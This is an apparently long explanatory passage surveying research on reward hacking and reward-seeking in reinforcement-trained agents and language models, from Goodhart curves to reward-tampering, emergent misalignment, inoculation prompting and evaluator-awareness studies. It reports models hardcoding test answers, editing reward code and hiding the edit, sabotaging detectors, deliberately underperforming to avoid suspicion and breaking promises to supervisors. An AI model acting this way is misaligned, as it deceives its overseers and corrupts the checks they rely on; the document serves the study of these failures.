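Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside language. They generated small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and gave each a true reward function and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. Then they optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. But the result shows that a decline doesn't require a neural network or a human judge.

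They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in which total reward rises. Optimization moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch improves both, but the true reward may fall after the turn.

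For example, an agent that starts idle can spend up to one hour a day mining diamonds and up to three hours polishing them. The evaluator gives one point for an hour of either. The true value of an hour of mining is 2, and that of an hour of polishing is −1 because polishing wears the stones down. The score rises fastest if the agent increases both equally. After an hour of each, the score is 2 and the true value is 1. Mining has then reached its limit, so only more polishing can raise the score. After three hours of polishing, the score is 4 and the true value is −1.

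The evaluator in this example is wrong about polishing from the start, but the mistake only dominates once the agent runs out of useful ways to raise the score. It is not a rare, bizarre error that a planner would have to seek out. Karwowski and colleagues computed their policies from a complete description of each world, so the argument applies to thorough optimization of a proxy in both training and planning.

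They also derive a stopping rule. If designers can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop optimizing once the proxy rises so slowly, relative to the change in behaviour, that some true reward within that angle might be falling. The rule prevented every decline in the true reward in their experiments. But it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward that the limit allows, and most of those would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if designers set the limit too low.

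### When the reward pays for means as well as ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the evaluator makes an easily overlooked mistake by giving some reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage, as well as for reaching the final goal.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the true reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and then the goal, where the reward is a large number $M$, before returning to the common state. Suppose $M$ is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

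Now suppose the evaluator gives 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1, an error that is small compared with the 100 for the goal. A full round now scores 105 in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this score will therefore stay there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues argue that people's judgments can easily produce such evaluators. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The standard method for training reward models, which OpenAI and DeepMind used for the backflip, assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If people also judge where it leads, the reward model learns to give reward for reaching promising positions. Marklund and colleagues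 prove that in an extreme case, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, the reward model learns the value function instead of the reward. An agent trained on it in the three-state world then stays in the intermediate state once $M$ is slightly more than 1, if leaving the common state takes long enough.

Their result about small errors covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the merely promising ones are easy to stay in, but leave the general proof to later work.

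The same numbers are harmless when used as a critic's values. A planner that looks a few steps ahead adds the critic's value only once, for the last state it simulates, so waiting in a promising position doesn't raise a plan's score. When the numbers are used as rewards, the agent receives them at every step, so it can gain by waiting.

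## Since 2024: tests of what reward-trained language models pursue

Overoptimization curves don't show what a trained model pursues. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find this out for language models trained with rewards. Many of their tests use programming tasks, because a script can score code automatically and models often cheat on such tasks.

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. The user supplies some tests, one of which wrongly expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model adds a line that returns 20 only for those inputs, and every test passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model may have wanted to look successful to the user, or it may have wanted the reward that passing tests brought during training. We could test which by changing who relies on the faulty test.

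| What the model wants | User and scoring script both rely on the faulty test | Only the user relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct function | Writes it and reports the error | Writes it and reports the error |
| To look successful to the user | Adds the special case | Adds the special case |
| Reward | Adds the special case | Has no reason to add it |

In real models, this comparison doesn't always show what the model pursues. A model trained to pursue the task may still add the special case if it treats the tests as the definition of the task. A model with only a habit of special-casing will do it everywhere without pursuing any goal. The comparison also works only if the model has information about who relies on which test.

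### Coins and coloured lines

Researchers had already seen this ambiguity in small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which it avoids enemies on its way from the left of a level to a coin. Only the coin brings a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level.

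The evaluator made no mistakes here, since it rewarded only agents that had reached the coin. But in training, getting the coin and getting to the end of the level had always earned the same reward. The agents pursued the coin more often when its position varied more in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeats the experiment and finds that even a little variety helps a lot. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

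In a second example, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains an agent in a maze with a reward of 10 for reaching a yellow line. This reward fits both a goal of reaching yellow things and a goal of reaching lines. The agent's choice between a yellow gem and a red line then shows which property it learned to pursue. If the designers meant lines and the agent goes to the gem, it has learned the wrong goal from correct rewards.

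These agents navigated towards a place or a colour rather than pursuing the intended goal or the evaluation, and their games contained no information that a reward function existed. This fits Turner's view that reward need not become the content of a goal, but it also gives some reason to doubt that correct rewards will produce the right goal.

### A chance to edit the reward function

Language models are trained on text about reward, evaluators and cheating before their reward training begins. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such a model would go in cheating by training it on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly. In the early tasks, it could agree with a user's politics or flatter the user's work. Later, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished tasks.

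The researchers kept the final task out of training. In it, the model could view and edit a mock-up of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward. In 32,768 trials, the model tried to edit the reward 45 times, and in 7 of these it also got past tests meant to detect the edit. A model that hadn't gone through the series made no attempts in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to cheat on the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

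Turner cites this experiment as evidence for his view, giving the count as 8 in 33,000. That is close to the number of successful cover-ups but omits most of the 45 attempts. The full count still supports his view, because it amounts to only about one attempt in 730 trials. A model that strongly valued reward for its own sake, and understood what the function did, would have edited it far more often.

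Even so, the number of tampering cases rose from zero after training that never rewarded tampering, so a model that has learned to flatter and cover up can occasionally go on to tamper with its reward function. The experiment is evidence against the model caring strongly about reward itself. It provides little evidence about whether the model cares about the task, since the training deliberately rewarded the model for neglecting it.

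### Turner's later position

As newer models kept cheating on coding tests, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He nearly agreed, and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong. Then he decided that the word "reward" had misled everyone, including him.

He says people use "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. Specification gaming means producing high-scoring output in an unintended way, such as hardcoding the expected answers. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function or searching for whatever input the particular reward model scores highest. His 2022 essay was about reward optimization. He thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

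However, the two can look identical from the outside, because a model that wants reward will also hardcode answers if that is the easiest way to get it. Turner accepts this and says that nobody knows how to test reliably for reward optimization that doesn't involve tampering, which partly explains the lack of clear cases.

He doesn't think the model's written reasoning settles the matter either. When a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake, and only that last case would contradict his essay.

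Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. That made sense for the robot in his diamond story. But a pretrained language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In his exchange with Demski, Turner had relied on the agent not knowing about reward early in training.

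He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the change in timing, he thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He also worries that models learn from their training text that smart AIs always pursue reward, and then behave that way themselves.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a system that meets three conditions:

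- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without the task over the task without more reward in over 70% of cases, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of it.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

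A stricter prediction is that reward optimization would not arise without help from what the model has read. To refute it, researchers would also have to show, for example, that the result holds in a model that never read anything about AI.

These conditions are stricter than his 2022 definition, which depended only on an agent's choices. A model that always gave up the task for a higher score, but never tampered with or deceived the scoring process, would count as a reward optimizer under that definition but would not refute his prediction.

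### When training rewards cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those cheats. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

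The model also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged: it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and about 12% of the time it tried to make that code less effective. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted on its own.

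Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Training rewarded the same cheats under both framings, but the resulting models behaved very differently elsewhere. As Turner had argued, then, a reward signal doesn't by itself determine what a model pursues. The result doesn't show that the model wanted reward, because a model might sabotage a detector either to keep earning reward by cheating or because it has come to see itself as the kind of AI that breaks rules.

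The update rule for policies may partly explain why framing matters. In a toy model, the logit for cheating is the sum of a general weight, which is always active, and a prompt weight, which is active only when the prompt permits cheating. The logit for honest work is always 0. The model cheats 5% of the time at first, and it is trained until it cheats 90% of the time.

| Prompt used in training | Cheating at the start of training | Rise in the general weight | Cheating afterwards, without the prompt |
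|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention cheating | 5% | 5.1 | 90% |
| Permits cheating, but the model ignores it at first | 5% | 2.6 | 41% |
| Permits cheating, and the model responds | 60% | 0.9 | 11% |

When the prompt is present, training splits each update between the general weight and a weight that has an effect only with the prompt. Once the prompt is removed, only the general weight still affects the model. If the prompt already makes the model cheat often, there is also less cheating for training to add.

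Real models show a similar pattern. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) measured how strongly prompts brought out an unwanted behaviour before training and how well the same prompts worked as inoculation. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for cheating on tests, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for replies in the style of a Reddit forum and 0.90 for reliance on a misleading pattern in the data. But three prompts that brought out a lot of sycophancy worked badly as inoculation, so the toy model leaves something out.

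Small differences in wording can matter too. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which on its own makes a model misbehave well beyond coding. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of this wider misbehavior, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

In the toy model, permission to cheat at any later time would immediately bring the rate back to 90%. Inoculated models have a similar weakness, since Tan and colleagues could bring the unwanted traits back fairly easily with a suitable prompt. Even "You write secure code" sometimes brought them back, perhaps because it resembles the training situation more than it contradicts it.

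*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that uses an invented word for a quarantined environment. The resulting model had a misalignment score of 0.21 under the usual prompt. The score rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. Prompts that negated the original instruction also often brought the misbehaviour back.

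In November 2026, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offered a partial explanation. A prompt was more likely to revive an inoculated behaviour if it put the network into an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in one model family, Qwen2.5.

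These experiments don't show a model coming to care about its task. Inoculation changes the situations in which the model misbehaves, and a user can still trigger the misbehaviour by accident with the wrong prompt. Nor are the experiments evidence that the model cares about evaluation, because it can learn to cheat in certain situations without thinking about who scores it.

### Cheating without a rewarded cheat

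Demski, Wentworth and Shah all worried about evaluators that reward the wrong thing. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an experiment that grew out of a suggestion by Turner, shows that a model can learn to cheat even if the evaluator never rewards the wrong thing.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. With this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, threw away the ones that cheated and checked the rest by hand. This left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning that led to it.

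The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these honest answers but removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they kept the instruction during training, it cheated less often, as one would expect.

The reasoning seems to explain this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one trace, it points out that a test expects the wrong minimum, considers working around it, and then writes the correct function anyway. Training reinforced the whole text, including the reasoning, so the model also learned to think about special cases without being asked.

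This can outweigh the honest endings. Suppose that before training, a model considers special-casing in 10% of its answers and does it in half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. After training, it considers special-casing in 50% of its answers but does it in only a fifth of those. It would then cheat 10% of the time, even though it was never trained on an answer that cheats.

A model that already cheats often should cheat less after this training. If it thinks about special-casing in 90% of its answers and does it in 80% of those, it cheats 72% of the time. Training can hardly make it think about cheating more often, so the honest endings have the larger effect. The researchers saw this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, cheated less. In every case,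 the model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in.

Turner called the result a win for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter pointed out that this runs two claims together. Training on a line of written reasoning clearly makes that line of reasoning more likely. But the update favours whatever change makes the text most likely, and that change needn't involve the same hidden computations that produced the text in the first place. The experiment tests the claim about written reasoning, and Turner's essays mostly concern hidden computations. (His own correction to the 2022 essay makes a similar point about policy gradients.)

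The researchers don't believe this is why the strongest models cheat today. Their training also differed from ordinary reinforcement learning, because they trained the model under one prompt on answers it had written under another. They hadn't yet trained on the answers without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

The result favours neither concern for the task nor concern for evaluation, since a habit of thinking about special cases is enough to explain it. It still matters to designers, because an evaluator that judges only the final answer can judge every answer correctly and yet strengthen reasoning that leads to bad answers later. Shah's proposal to let the evaluator see the reasoning behind a plan would help, provided that the reasoning the model writes down is what produces the plan.

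### Which motivations training selects for

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model" as a way to think about which motivations training is most likely to leave in place when several produce the same rewarded behaviour. They consider the patterns of thought that might drive an AI's behaviour, and ask which of these lead to actions that cause training to keep them. Patterns that do so are more likely to influence the AI after deployment.

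*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, describes three kinds of pattern that do equally well by this standard:

- A fitness-seeker wants influence over the deployed model's behaviour as an end in itself, or wants something close to it, such as reward.
- A schemer wants the same influence as a means, because it brings long-term power that the AI can use for some other goal.
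- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as hardcoding test cases and telling users what they want to hear.

In training, schemers, reward-seekers and kludges all cheat whenever cheating earns reward. In deployment, a schemer might disable oversight or influence how developers train later models. A reward-seeker might manipulate people if that became a good way to get reward. A kludge is less likely to do any of this competently, because training didn't prepare it for these strategies.

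A diamond agent that has only ever mined could be any of the three. An agent that simply wants diamonds would earn as much as the others until it had the chance to try the photograph. It would then earn less, which is why Christiano expected selection to favour reward-seekers.

The theory can't distinguish between motivations that earn the same reward, so it can't establish on its own whether models care about evaluation. The follow-up acknowledges that the theory also omits many of the specific ways a motivation might arise, as well as the effects of an AI reflecting on its motives, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. The follow-up compares this reflection to human culture, which explains much of what people want but wasn't directly produced by ancestral selection pressure. AIs with better memory and more communication between copies might develop in a similar way after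 deployment.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes reward-seekers that want reward for the current training episode from those that want reward for a larger self, such as every model with the same parameters. Only the second kind could have a reason to accept a low score now so that its successors can score higher.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misbehaviour of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. This is an interpretation of mixed evidence, some of which comes from what models write about the systems that score them.

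### Models that reason about their evaluators

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) examined how often models reason about their evaluators and oversight. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where players sometimes choose a move using knowledge their characters don't have.

The researchers studied a part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about evaluators and oversight became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. This happened even in tests where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

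The reasoning responded to incentives. In one set-up, the model answered questions after learning that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. During training, its reasoning referred more and more often to being in an evaluation. These references did not increase in a version where a low score would stop deployment.

In some of its reasoning, the model speculated explicitly about hidden tests that might catch a trick, keywords that an automated judge might look for, and which answer would "maximize final reward". It also developed its own terms, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be observing or scoring it.

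A model can think about an evaluator without caring about its verdict. In one test that researchers followed closely, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. They found no sign of the malicious persona that appears in some cases of emergent misalignment, and the model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this stretch of training. They concluded that its written reasoning didn't reveal why it took the misaligned actions.

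Later alignment training had mixed effects. On a test where the model can falsify logs to avoid penalties, reasoning about evaluation fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test where a high score prevents deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The improvement on log falsification may mean that the model now behaves well for good reasons, or that it no longer writes down its thoughts about the evaluator. OpenAI's researchers said they were working on ways to tell which.

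*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from other models. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of an evaluator, including in some episodes where the model wrote nothing about one.

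Anthropic's researchers went further with Claude Fable 5 by suppressing the model's internal representation of the evaluator. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation had been helping it score well. This is stronger evidence than written remarks that the model cares about evaluation, although a model might also use what it knows about the evaluator to work out what the task requires.

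Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. This is evidence against the model caring about the task itself, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted a high score for its own sake or for something the score would bring.

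### Changing what a model believes about its evaluator

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a test that doesn't depend on what a model writes. If a model follows its evaluator, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the evaluator change. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which this happens.

Telling the model what the evaluator rewards doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one example, a model sided with users over the stated evaluator because it expected that answer to be rewarded. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, style guides and video scripts. These described what someone wanted, without showing any AI acting on it.

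Early attempts failed because the model inferred one party's wishes from another's. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must want people to follow the law. A shift towards what the evaluator rewards could be misleading in the same way if the model assumes that users want it too.

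They solved this by setting the evaluator against another party. One copy of the model learns that the evaluator prefers feature $f$ while the developer prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's output has feature $f$, $G$ stands for the evaluator and $D$ for the other party. In the diamond example, $f$ could be putting up the photograph:

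| What the agent follows | Evaluator wants photographs, owner wants diamonds | Evaluator wants diamonds, owner wants photographs | Difference in photograph rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own goal of having diamonds | Mines | Mines | 0 |
| The owner | Mines | Photograph | −100 points |
| The evaluator | Photograph | Mines | +100 points |

The researchers began with choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from the same stretch of o3's training that OpenAI had studied, and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the evaluator as training went on, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Preferences changed comparatively little when the evaluator wasn't one of the two parties. The trend was strong on two of the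 four main tests and weak or mixed on the others.

They then tested a more important choice. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the evaluator rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
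|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so learning that the evaluator rewards finishing the task changed little. It became mostly honest when it learned that the evaluator rewards honesty. Its good behaviour depended on what it thought would score well. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure in every case. It then reasoned that the evaluator would run unit tests and fail it, so it made the promise and broke it. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar contrast between the early and late models.

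The method also detected models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they passed by editing the tests. The researchers measured how far each model's coding style followed the evaluator before and after this training. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain the change. At least in gpt-oss-120b, rewarded cheating seems to have produced a broader tendency to do what the evaluator wants.

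To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the evaluator, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for each model. On the three other tests, it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the evaluator. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, since the original model already leaned that way.

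This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model care about evaluation. It comes from one training run, before safety training, and mostly from short tasks. The conclusion also depends on the invented documents having changed only the intended beliefs. The researchers refined their documents and training recipe at length before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a small difference in a new model might only mean that the method had failed.

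The result does not refute Turner's prediction. When the late model believed that the evaluator rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. This looks like choosing reward over the task, but the documents had also changed what counted as doing well, and the model did not try to interfere with its reward.

The measure doesn't show why a model follows its evaluator, either. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), says that a model may value approval as an end in itself, or seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. In both cases, the model would follow the evaluator as long as the evaluator had power over it. If that power ended, a model that had sought approval only to avoid modification would have no reason to keep seeking it.
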